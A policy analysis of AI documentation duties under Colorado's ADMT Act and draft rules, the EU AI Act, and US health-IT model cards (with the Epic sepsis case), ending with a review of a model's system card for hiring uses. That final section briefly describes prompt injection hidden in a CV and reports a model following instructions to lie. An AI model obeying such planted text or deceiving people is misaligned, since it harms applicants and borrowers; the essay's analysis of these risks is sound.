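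The August draft also says that the description of training data must give deployers a "meaningful understanding" of the data and state whether it includes sensitive or biometric data. Instructions "should" explain, as appropriate, how to determine the main factors behind an output, which would partly close the gap on human review. "Should" is weaker than the "must" that the draft uses for the general statement.

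The draft's rule on withholding information is stricter than the act's. The act puts the duty to tell the deployer about withheld information inside the fifth item, so a developer could argue that it applies only to that item. The draft applies the duty to everything that § 6-1-1702 requires and makes the developer cite its legal authority for withholding. A developer that claims a trade secret must also find another way to satisfy the requirement without revealing the secret. For instance, a developer that will not name the companies that supplied its loan records would still have to say what kind of records they are.

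A further draft rule would require *midstream developers*, companies that build someone else's covered ADMT into their own product, to obtain the original developer's documentation where they reasonably can and pass it on. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models. The rule refers to documentation created under § 6-1-1704, but that section contains the deployer's duties, so the intended reference is presumably § 6-1-1702. Either way, if a language model falls outside the act because of its usage policy, its developer has created no such documentation for a midstream developer to pass on.

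The August draft does not specify whether missing tests count as a "known limitation". A rule counting them as one would restore much of what deployers lost when the evaluation item was removed. The attorney general could still adopt such a rule, since Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that his office asked whether the rules should set detailed requirements for disclosing known limitations.

Most of the business criticism in October concerned other provisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, to a presumption that determines which systems the act covers. The interim draft presumes that a system's output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agrees with it.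 Crenshaw argues that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. He is right that agreement proves little by itself. But the deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, and only the deployer has records of what the reviewer did. Without some presumption, a lender could take its whole system outside the act by having an employee approve each score.

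Crenshaw also wants deployers to disclose only categories of data sources. The interim draft requires them to name each data broker, school or employer, and presumes that they know the sources their vendors use. He calls this infeasible for companies with many vendors. It would be if vendors told them nothing, but the act obliges developers to supply what deployers need for their notices, so a deployer that must name its sources has grounds to demand the names from the developer. The naming requirement covers the data that the system uses to judge a particular person, not its training data.

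Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw answers that this statement is not binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules are published. That request has merit for the parts of the rules that go beyond the act, but developers have been able to read the five items since May.

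Consumer groups, by contrast, found the draft too lenient. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step in their October comments, but argued that deployers could still use several provisions to evade responsibility. In Virginia, too, their concern was who could escape the law.

The attorney general must adopt rules on consumer notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day developers' duties begin. The act permits rules on developer documentation but does not require them, so he could meet the deadline without adopting the list of unintended uses.

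## The EU AI Act: instructions for use and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for likely misuse and warn deployers about it, a requirement Colorado dropped in 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the documentation duties for credit scores, hiring tools and similar systems do not begin until 2 December 2027.

The Act calls the developer a "provider". Its own list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment, managing workers, school and university admissions, public benefits, creditworthiness, and life and health insurance. Private renting has no separate entry, but the creditworthiness entry is not confined to loans, so it may well cover a tool that predicts whether tenants will pay. Whether a system falls under the list depends on what the developer intends it for. A developer can also conclude that a listed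 system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as the car-loan model does.

### A file for the authorities and instructions for deployers

The amended text of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, requires two documents. Article 11 requires *technical documentation*, a file that lets the authorities judge whether the system complies. The developer writes it before selling the system, keeps it up to date and holds it for ten years. Article 13 requires *instructions for use*, which accompany the system to the deployer and must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The file contains a copy of the instructions and a great deal more:

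| Subject | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Technical file (Annex IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The level to expect, and the metrics | Also signed and dated test reports, and why the metrics are suitable |
| Accuracy for particular groups | "When appropriate" | Accuracy for the groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used; tests for discriminatory impact |
| Training and test data | Relevant information, "when appropriate" | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data, where relevant; main characteristics of the test data |
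| Design | What the deployer needs to interpret the output | General logic, main design choices, assumptions and trade-offs |
| Risks | Circumstances that may create them | Also a detailed description of how the developer manages them |

The accuracy figures are a real gain for deployers, since Colorado's 2024 Act required only a description of the tests.

The words "when appropriate" weaken the requirements in the next two rows. A developer might give the authorities its error rates for each ethnic group but argue that the lender does not need them. That argument would be hard to defend if the rates differed much, because a known difference may lead to discrimination, and the duty to disclose such risks has no similar qualifier.

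The division between what authorities and deployers see is sharper for training data. Annex IV asks for "datasheets" on this data, but they stay in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand and must keep confidential. Deployers get only the information that is relevant to the system's intended purpose. A developer could therefore tell car lenders which borrowers its records cover without mentioning that the records contain no rent payments, since rent has nothing to do with car loans.

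Under Annex VIII, the developer must also submit the instructions for use to the EU's public database of high-risk systems, except for certain systems in law enforcement, migration and border control. A landlord who buys scores through a reseller and has no contract with the developer could look them up there. Publication may also make developers more guarded in what they write, since competitors and claimants' lawyers can read it.

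Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life or health insurance. These deployers must identify specific risks to the people affected, taking into account the developer's instructions. The car lender must do this, but a private employer using a hiring tool generally need not.

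### What counts as foreseeable misuse

Most of Article 13(3) covers the system as the developer designed it, including human oversight, maintenance and the interpretation of outputs. Two entries go further, and one of them requires the developer to state any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the system's accuracy. This entry does not mention the intended purpose, so it arguably covers the car-loan model's weaker performance on renters.

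The other entry is the centre of the EU's approach. The developer must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the deployer uses the system as intended or "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". Both terms have definitions in Article 3:

- The *intended purpose* is the use for which the developer intends the system, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the instructions, the technical file, and the developer's "promotional or sales materials and statements".
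- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

The Act's definition of misuse does not require bad faith. A landlord who uses a car-loan score in the honest belief that it predicts rent payments is misusing the model. A property company is also misusing it if its software automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, when the developer designed the model to support a human underwriter. A system's purpose includes its conditions of use, so even a car lender would be misusing the model if it automated rejections this way.

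Under the EU AI Act, as under Colorado's 2026 Act, marketing a system to landlords makes tenant screening an intended purpose, even if the instructions rule it out. The developer must then do more than give a warning. Article 10 requires its data to be sufficiently representative of the people it intends the system to be used on, and Article 9 requires it to test the system for that purpose.

The misuse entry covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A model that misjudges tenants of one ethnic group more often than others puts their right to non-discrimination at risk. But if the model misjudges all tenants equally badly, the developer could argue that it is merely a poor product, and the landlord would then have to rely on the entry about accuracy.

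It is also unclear whether developers must name the uses they rule out. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, explains that deployers should learn about "intended and precluded uses", with examples where appropriate. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties, and Article 13 does not mention precluded uses. A developer might therefore write that accuracy "may be lower for people without a car loan", which is true but much less useful to a landlord than "not for tenant screening".

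Article 26 of the EU AI Act obliges deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions for use, so a clear warning in those instructions has legal force. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Like Colorado's liability rules, this obligation gives developers a reason to write many prohibitions. But a developer that lists prohibitions without explaining the risks has not met Article 13, which requires the instructions to describe the circumstances that create risk.

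### How the developer has to look for it

Article 9 requires a *risk management system*, a process that the developer repeats throughout the AI system's life. For the car-loan model, the developer would first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of scoring applicants. It would then estimate how likely and severe the risks are, both in car lending and in foreseeable misuse such as tenant screening. After release, it would add any risks it finds through monitoring. Finally, it would reduce the risks, starting with changes to the design, then controls for risks it cannot remove, and information or training for deployers.

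Under this procedure, a developer gains nothing by leaving renters out of its analysis, because the technical file must describe the risk management system in detail. A file with no analysis of misuse is itself evidence of a violation.

The duty is limited, however. The article requires testing only for the intended purpose, so the developer can estimate the risk to renters without testing the model on them. It is also inconsistent about which risks require measures. One paragraph requires them for the risks of intended use, while a later one refers to all the risks the developer has identified and evaluated, which would include those of misuse. The whole article covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or "adequate technical information". That still includes the landlord's case, because one sentence about the missing tests would reduce the risk considerably.

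The EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, report to the developer, which Colorado's 2024 Act did not require. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, they must also tell the authorities and stop using the system.

Few outsiders will read the file before the system goes on sale. For most uses on the Annex III list, the developer checks its own documentation and declares that the system complies. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, only biometric systems on that list currently come under the rules for independent assessment bodies. The quality of the misuse analysis therefore depends mostly on the developer's staff and on the prospect of a later inspection.

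### When someone else takes over the developer's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer, reseller or other company becomes the provider and takes on all the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

| What happens | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|
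| A reseller offers the car-loan model to landlords under its own brand | The reseller |
| A car lender retrains the model in a way the developer had not planned, which affects its compliance | The lender |
| An employer ranks job applicants with a program for marketing copy | Probably the employer |
| A landlord uses the unchanged car-loan model on tenants | Probably still the original developer |

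The conclusion in the third row is only probable, because Article 3 defines the intended purpose by the original developer's statements, which an employer cannot literally change. But the provision would achieve little if an employer could avoid it by using the program for hiring without changing those statements.

The rule on changed purposes does not cover the landlord, because it applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, and the car-loan model was. The rule on modifications does not cover him either, because he has not changed the system. He therefore probably remains a deployer who is breaking the instructions. If the reseller runs the model and sends him only the scores, he may not even be a deployer, since the Act defines one as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority.

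The employer in the third row has a harder task than any deployer in Colorado because it must produce a technical file, a risk analysis and instructions for a program whose training data it has never seen. The original developer must help by providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The Digital Omnibus specified these three forms of help and added a fine for refusing to provide them.

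But the original developer owes no help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale is probably enough. Someone still has to write the documentation, which is not the case under Colorado's exclusion for chatbots with a usage policy. An employer that understands this would probably buy a program designed for hiring, which may be the rule's most useful effect, but one that has never heard of Article 25 will carry on without any documents.

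### What a completed file looks like

The duties do not yet apply, so the best evidence of how developers would complete the required documentation comes from trials. Lucaj and colleagues, several from companies such as Volkswagen and Zalando, turned the Act's requirements into three linked templates, one each for data, models and whole applications. They filled in one example of each and interviewed 15 users.

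Two examples come from an online shop that estimates customers' body measurements from photographs to recommend clothing sizes. The first documents a dataset of skin tones. Most people in it have light skin, so a developer who reuses it can expect weaker results for people with darker skin. The second documents a model that cuts out a customer's silhouette. The model works equally well across genders and skin tones, but its performance varies measurably with body shape. Even for the shapes it handles worst, the average error is smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. The documentation also warns that small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of the system, so whoever builds the final product should test it as a whole.

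Deployers need this kind of information because it covers how groups differ, by how much, and what to do about it. But recommending trouser sizes is not a high-risk use. The one high-risk example is a system that monitors building sites through cameras and sensors and raises an alarm when, for example, a worker lacks protective equipment. Its documentation covers the intended users, data flows, limitations, and the people who check each alarm. A careful developer would also have to consider that a site manager might use the same video to time workers' breaks.

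The interviews suggest that this last step is difficult. One user objected to the opening sections on suitable and unsuitable uses because developers find it hard to predict inappropriate ones. Lucaj and colleagues kept the sections and added examples, arguing that the sections are fundamental to defining liability. Their templates also have a section for "known usages" that companies further down the chain can contribute to. If landlords or their software suppliers filled it in, the car-loan developer would not have to guess. But landlords have little reason to report that they are ignoring the instructions, so the section will work better for unplanned uses than for prohibited ones.

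Seven users worried that templates covering the whole life of a system would overwhelm people who work on one part of it. Some wanted to know how much they could write without giving away intellectual property. They were advised to describe a model's type and architecture but leave out how the company fine-tuned it. That is sensible for instructions that anyone can read, but less so for the file, which the authorities must keep confidential and may need in full. Three users asked what to write about work they had not done themselves, such as the processing of data bought from another company.

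Several developers also did not see why they should record technical settings. Lucaj and colleagues respond with the example of a loan model. If its developer adjusts the settings only to improve overall accuracy, the model may approve fewer people from groups whose profiles resemble those of previously rejected applicants. A record of the settings would let an inspector find the cause.

Only two of the 15 users, both legal academics, knew the Act's documentation requirements. The sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and awareness has probably grown since. The study also cannot show that a completed template would satisfy an authority, because no authority has yet had to judge one.

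### Standards, costs and the Digital Omnibus

Users most often asked for standards, and the Act depends on them too. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A developer may use another method, but must then describe it in detail in the technical file. A standard could also set out steps for finding misuse and a point at which to stop, which could answer the objection that Colorado's developers would never have known when their list of foreseeable uses was complete.

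The standards and the Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk were both late. The guidance was due by 2 February 2026, but the law firm Paul Weiss still described it as a draft after the Omnibus appeared in July. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the Omnibus that such delays made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Estimates of that burden are rough. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for all compliance work, including documentation, on certain high-risk systems. A company that sells the car-loan model to 200 lenders could recover the higher figure by charging each of them about €200. Recovering the cost would be harder for a start-up with three customers, or for an employer that becomes the provider of a tool only it uses. Some of the users whom Lucaj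 and colleagues interviewed also complained that small firms could not afford commercial compliance tools.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real". The second claim is largely accurate for documentation, since the Omnibus left Articles 9 and 13 unchanged. Whether that is a fault depends on why compliance is expensive. The Parliament and Council attribute much of the cost to missing standards and authorities, and if they are right, more time is a reasonable remedy. Lucaj and colleagues concede that thorough documentation takes time and may be hard to sustain, but argue that effective governance is impossible without an overview of the whole system. Neither argument helps a small developer much if the standards turn out to be long and expensive to follow.

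The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

Small and medium-sized developers may complete the technical file using a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. The option applies only to the file, not to the instructions, so a lender should receive the same information from a small developer as from a large one. The Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender whose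 developer supplies no error rates for ethnic groups now has a clearer legal basis for calculating them itself.

The clarified grace period may affect deployers more than any other change. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt further units of the same type and model. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) dates the Act's full effect to 2028, but systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, and unchanged systems for private customers have no deadline. If the car-loan developer makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without writing instructions under Article 13. It is unclear whether retraining on new records would count as a significant design change. If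 it does, developers have a reason to leave old models as they are, even as borrowers' circumstances change and the scores become less accurate.

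## Clinical software in the United States: a required card and the proposal to remove it

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required companies that sell health-record software to American hospitals to show users a fixed list of facts about each predictive tool they supply. This requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The EU's similar documentation duties for high-risk AI begin in December 2027. Unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, HTI-1 took effect, so companies have had to write the documents.

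The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and according to ONC (2025), 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. A company that wants to sell record software to hospitals therefore has little choice but to have it certified. ONC (2024) added the new duties to its certification requirements in January 2024.

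Before HTI-1, certified software had to give a few facts about the clinical advice it displayed. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists these as a citation, the developer, the funding source and the dates of release and revision. HTI-1 kept these items for advice based on published evidence and added a much longer list for tools that learn from data, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of being readmitted soon.

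### What the card contains

The list has 31 "source attributes" in nine groups. ONC later called it the AI "model card". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the list the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

| Group | What the developer describes | May the developer mark it as unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what its output means | No |
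| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs a decision or replaces it | No |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Tasks, situations and patients for which users should not apply the tool; known risks and limitations; inappropriate settings and uses | No |
| Development | Whom the training data included and excluded, how well they represent different groups, and how relevant they are to the setting | No |
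| Fairness | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | No |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on data from another source, where, how, and on which patients | Yes |
| Performance | Validity and fairness on data from the original source and on outside data; studies of the effect on patients | Only the outside data and the studies |
| Maintenance | How, and how often, someone monitors validity and fairness; results on the hospital's own data | Only the hospital's results |
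| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Yes |

A hospital learns much more from this list than from the disclosures required by Colorado's 2024 Act, which did not have to include test results. However, HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a weak tool could have a complete card. It also let developers choose which measures to report, and they could pick the most flattering ones.

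Like Colorado's 2026 Act, the rule asks for known risks and limitations, not foreseeable ones. Other requirements make up for much of the difference. For example, if a developer has no external validation to report, its software must indicate that the information is unavailable. A hospital can then see that the developer has no test on outside data to show, and that nobody may have done one.

HTI-1 also required developers of predictive tools to analyse risks, including those to validity, reliability, fairness, safety and privacy, take steps to reduce them, and publish a summary. Developers therefore had to look for risks without waiting for complaints, though the requirement did not guarantee that they would analyse them well.

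### When the tool comes from another company

Hospitals often run one company's predictive tool inside another company's record software. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty to complete the card applies to tools supplied as part of certified software. The record company therefore has to complete the card for its own tools and for any outside tool it includes in its product, such as a start-up's sepsis alert. It has to get the facts about the training data from the start-up, much as Colorado's draft rules would require midstream developers to do.

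If the hospital buys the same alert directly from the start-up, nobody has to complete the card. The record software must have fields where hospital staff can enter the information, but HTI-1 doesn't require the start-up to supply it. The same applies to a tool the hospital built itself.

This limit exists because ONC certifies record software, not medical AI in general. The effect is still odd, because a hospital's right to the card depends on who sold it the tool. A record company could also avoid the work by leaving other companies' tools out of its product and letting customers buy them separately.

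### What outside testing found in Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a large seller of health-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and told customers that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

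*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used patient records to identify sepsis, which developed in 7% of stays, and compared these cases with the scores the model had produced beforehand. The model's AUC was 0.63.

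An alert set at a score of 6, which is within the range that Epic recommended, would have gone off in 18% of all stays in the study and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts would have been for patients who had it. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had been late with antibiotics, but this was only 7% of the sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. This objection is fair for the alert figures, which would have changed with a different threshold, but weaker for the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on Michigan's own records might have improved the AUC, but in that case customers needed to know that it might perform poorly without retraining.

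STAT, a health news site, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data. The Michigan result is therefore not evidence of how well the current version works.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) retested the original model on more recent Michigan records. Its AUC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded scores from after clinicians had started to respond, the model did no better than chance. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics, and these orders enter the record the model uses to calculate its score. The model was partly picking up what doctors already suspected,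 which is of little use as an early warning.

A developer can honestly report an AUC of 0.83 without knowing that the figure depends on the timing of the scores or on the three health systems that supplied the data. If Epic had only its own tests, a card listing only known limitations could have been truthful in 2018 without warning hospitals of what the Michigan study later found. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time that study appeared. The limitation became known because a university hospital had the data, the statisticians and the freedom to publish, rather than through any requirement on the developer.

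The card required by HTI-1 would have been of limited help in 2018. A hospital would have read that the training data came from three health systems and, if nobody had validated the model elsewhere, that no external validation was available. It could not have predicted from this that the AUC would fall to 0.63, but it would have had good reason to run the model silently on its own patients before letting its alerts interrupt nurses. After 2021, the study's results would have belonged on the card, where hospitals without a research department could have found them.

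Many hospitals don't run such tests. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of these got them from their record-software company. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data, so a large minority were relying on evidence from elsewhere. 44% had checked for bias. The survey predates HTI-1's cards, so it can't show whether they led to more checks.

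### The government's reasons for removing the card

On 29 December 2025, a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to end it in a rule called HTI-5. The rule would remove all of the "model card" requirements, according to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It would also end the duty to manage risks. The older items on citations and funding would be deleted too, so hospitals would lose more information than HTI-1 had added.

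ONC justified the proposal partly on political grounds. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC conceded that it had first proposed the cards more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but argued that the cards had served many of the same aims as the order.

ONC also gave practical reasons for the proposal. Software companies had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any attribute. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians choosing a tool.

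The companies may well be right about clinicians. A nurse with a sepsis alert on the screen has to decide whether to call a doctor and won't stop to read about the demographics of the training data. But ONC supports this claim with a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to write the cards, and cites no count of how often users opened them. Such a count should be possible, since record software can log what its users click on. HTI-1 had set up a programme for companies to report statistics on the use of their software, and ONC could have added card views to it. A hospital committee that reads a card and turns the tool down also has no reason to publish the fact, so the lack of public evidence after a year is a poor guide to whether anyone read the cards.

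The second reason was that the promised benefits had not appeared. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025 it had found no published research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices, or that anyone had removed a deficient algorithm because of them. A regulator that predicts savings on this scale should eventually be able to point to some of them, so the criticism is reasonable, but it came very early. Hospitals take months or years to choose software, and researchers then need time to study the results. The Michigan study, for example, was published in 2021 and used records that ended in October 2019.

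ONC's third reason was uneven treatment. Health-record companies complained that they had to document their predictive tools while other companies selling similar AI to the same hospitals did not. The start-up's sepsis alert shows that this is a real defect. Removing the card would treat the sellers equally, but the hospital would have no right to documentation from either. ONC can't regulate every seller of medical AI through its certification programme, so the alternative was to accept an incomplete rule until another agency or Congress filled the gap.

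ONC could also have shortened the card, for instance by keeping only the fields on intended use, known limitations, training data and external validation. It took a similar approach to another requirement in the same proposal. Software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of patient data, even telephone numbers, and ONC proposed to limit this to the data such tools are likely to use.

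### The comments

Most public comments on this part of HTI-5 opposed it, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the final rule. Some commenters responded to ONC's point about readers by saying that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software, oversee it and investigate safety problems, not for the clinician at the bedside. HTI-1 had been written partly for those staff, since one of its aims was to help organisations decide whether to adopt a tool.

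The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label in a letter urging ONC to preserve transparency. Few shoppers read every line of a label, which fits ONC's point that few users read the card in full, but a hospital dietitian may rely on the label when ordering for hundreds of patients.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, was more open to change. ACP (2026) warned that doctors who can't tell whether a tool suits their patients may trust it less and face higher liability costs. If ONC thought the existing card needed improvement, the college wanted a different framework, with stricter oversight for riskier tools and accountability for developers. This would have addressed the complaint about burden better than removing the card entirely, because a tool that predicts missed appointments does not need the same documentation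 as one that predicts sepsis.

TechTarget reported that WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, also opposed changing the requirements for decision-support tools. WEDI warned more generally that companies might keep their certified features at first and then drop them as their products developed. A card could disappear this way, or it could stay on the screen unchanged while the model behind it changed. An outdated card might be worse than a missing one, because a hospital could mistake an old accuracy figure for a current one.

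The software companies supported removing the cards. After ONC published its decision, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed the adoption of several of its recommendations. The association's statement didn't mention the cards, but the letter that ONC cited already contained the companies' arguments against them.

### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The final rule kept the requirements for privacy, security and usability but removed the card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted paragraphs, which cover both source attributes and risk management. Most of the rule takes effect on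 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, presents the changes as a way to reduce costs and make room for new data exchange standards. The estimated $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, not just the removal of the cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards, and added that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

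FDA rules do not replace the card. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the agency's review. One condition for staying outside it is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, which gives developers a reason to explain how a tool reaches its output. But that condition does not expressly require them to report who tested the tool on patients whose data was not used to develop it.

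The discrimination rule requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to find out which of their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals need information from developers to do this. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians that the new requirements would give them access to information that could help them comply with the rule. From 28 December, hospitals still have this duty, but health record companies no longer have to supply the information. State law may not help. Colorado's 2026 Act mostly exempts hospitals and the contractors that serve them.

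Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, ask for them again with every update, and do their own monitoring of the tools. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, especially since health record companies have already written the cards for their existing products. A rural hospital with one IT manager probably can't. It is also less likely to have anyone who could repeat the Michigan study, so it depends most on the developer's account of how the tool performed elsewhere.

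## General-purpose models: system cards, usage policies and government buyers

Epic built its sepsis model for one task, but customers can use the same large language model to write code, answer a patient's question or rank job applicants. An employer may get such a model inside a finished hiring tool. The company that makes the tool (the *toolmaker*) sends each CV to the model and shows the recruiter the result. The model's developer may not know that the tool exists.

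The employer can still read the developer's public system card for the model and its usage policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with the model.

### What the tests tell an employer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was published on 1 September and is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same language model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users, so a hiring tool would normally run on Fable. Much of the card covers dangers that have little to do with hiring, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. No heading in the table of contents mentions hiring, lending or housing, but a few of the tests are relevant to them.

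The closest is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in which the model reads a short scene and answers a question about it. In one example, the two organisers of a book club are aged 78 and 22, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The scene contains no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version of the scene supplies the missing facts. Anthropic reports how often the model answers each version correctly and whether its mistakes follow social stereotypes.

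An employer can learn from this benchmark whether the model makes assumptions about older people without evidence, but not whether it ranks older applicants lower. A ranking has no "unknown" option, and CVs contain plenty of evidence, some of which differs between groups for reasons unrelated to the job. A model could answer every benchmark question correctly and still rank applicants lower for career breaks, which women take more often than men.

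Other results concern reliability. An applicant can use white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the model to rank them first, a trick known as *prompt injection*. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. It also found the model less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs, which in hiring could mean qualifications that an applicant never claimed. On factual questions answered from memory, however, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. A toolmaker should therefore not rely on the model's memory to check whether a foreign university is accredited.

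One finding was that the model followed instructions to lie more often than recent Claude models did, if it rated the harm as low. A lender that uses the model to explain rejections to borrowers therefore has good reason to check that the explanations give the real grounds.

These figures also depend on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time on Anthropic's own website with the company's default prompt. A toolmaker writes its own prompt, so neither figure applies to its product. Bias could also vary with the prompt, and only a test of the finished hiring tool would show whether it does.

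This is a fair reason for the developer to leave the final test to the toolmaker, but a weaker reason to publish no hiring test at all. A developer could give its model thousands of CVs that are identical except for the name and report how the rankings differ. The results would not certify any particular tool, but every toolmaker could use them to decide what to check, and the developer would have to run the test only once for each model.

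The card describes the training data in less than a page. The data was a proprietary mix of public internet content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which Anthropic deduplicated and filtered. An employer cannot tell from this whether the data included records of past hiring decisions. A toolmaker could use the description to list the categories of training data, as Colorado requires, but not to cover personal data, which the description does not mention.

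Anthropic replaced the model ten weeks later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the section on training. A toolmaker that switches to the new model has to repeat its tests, because the old results are for a different product.

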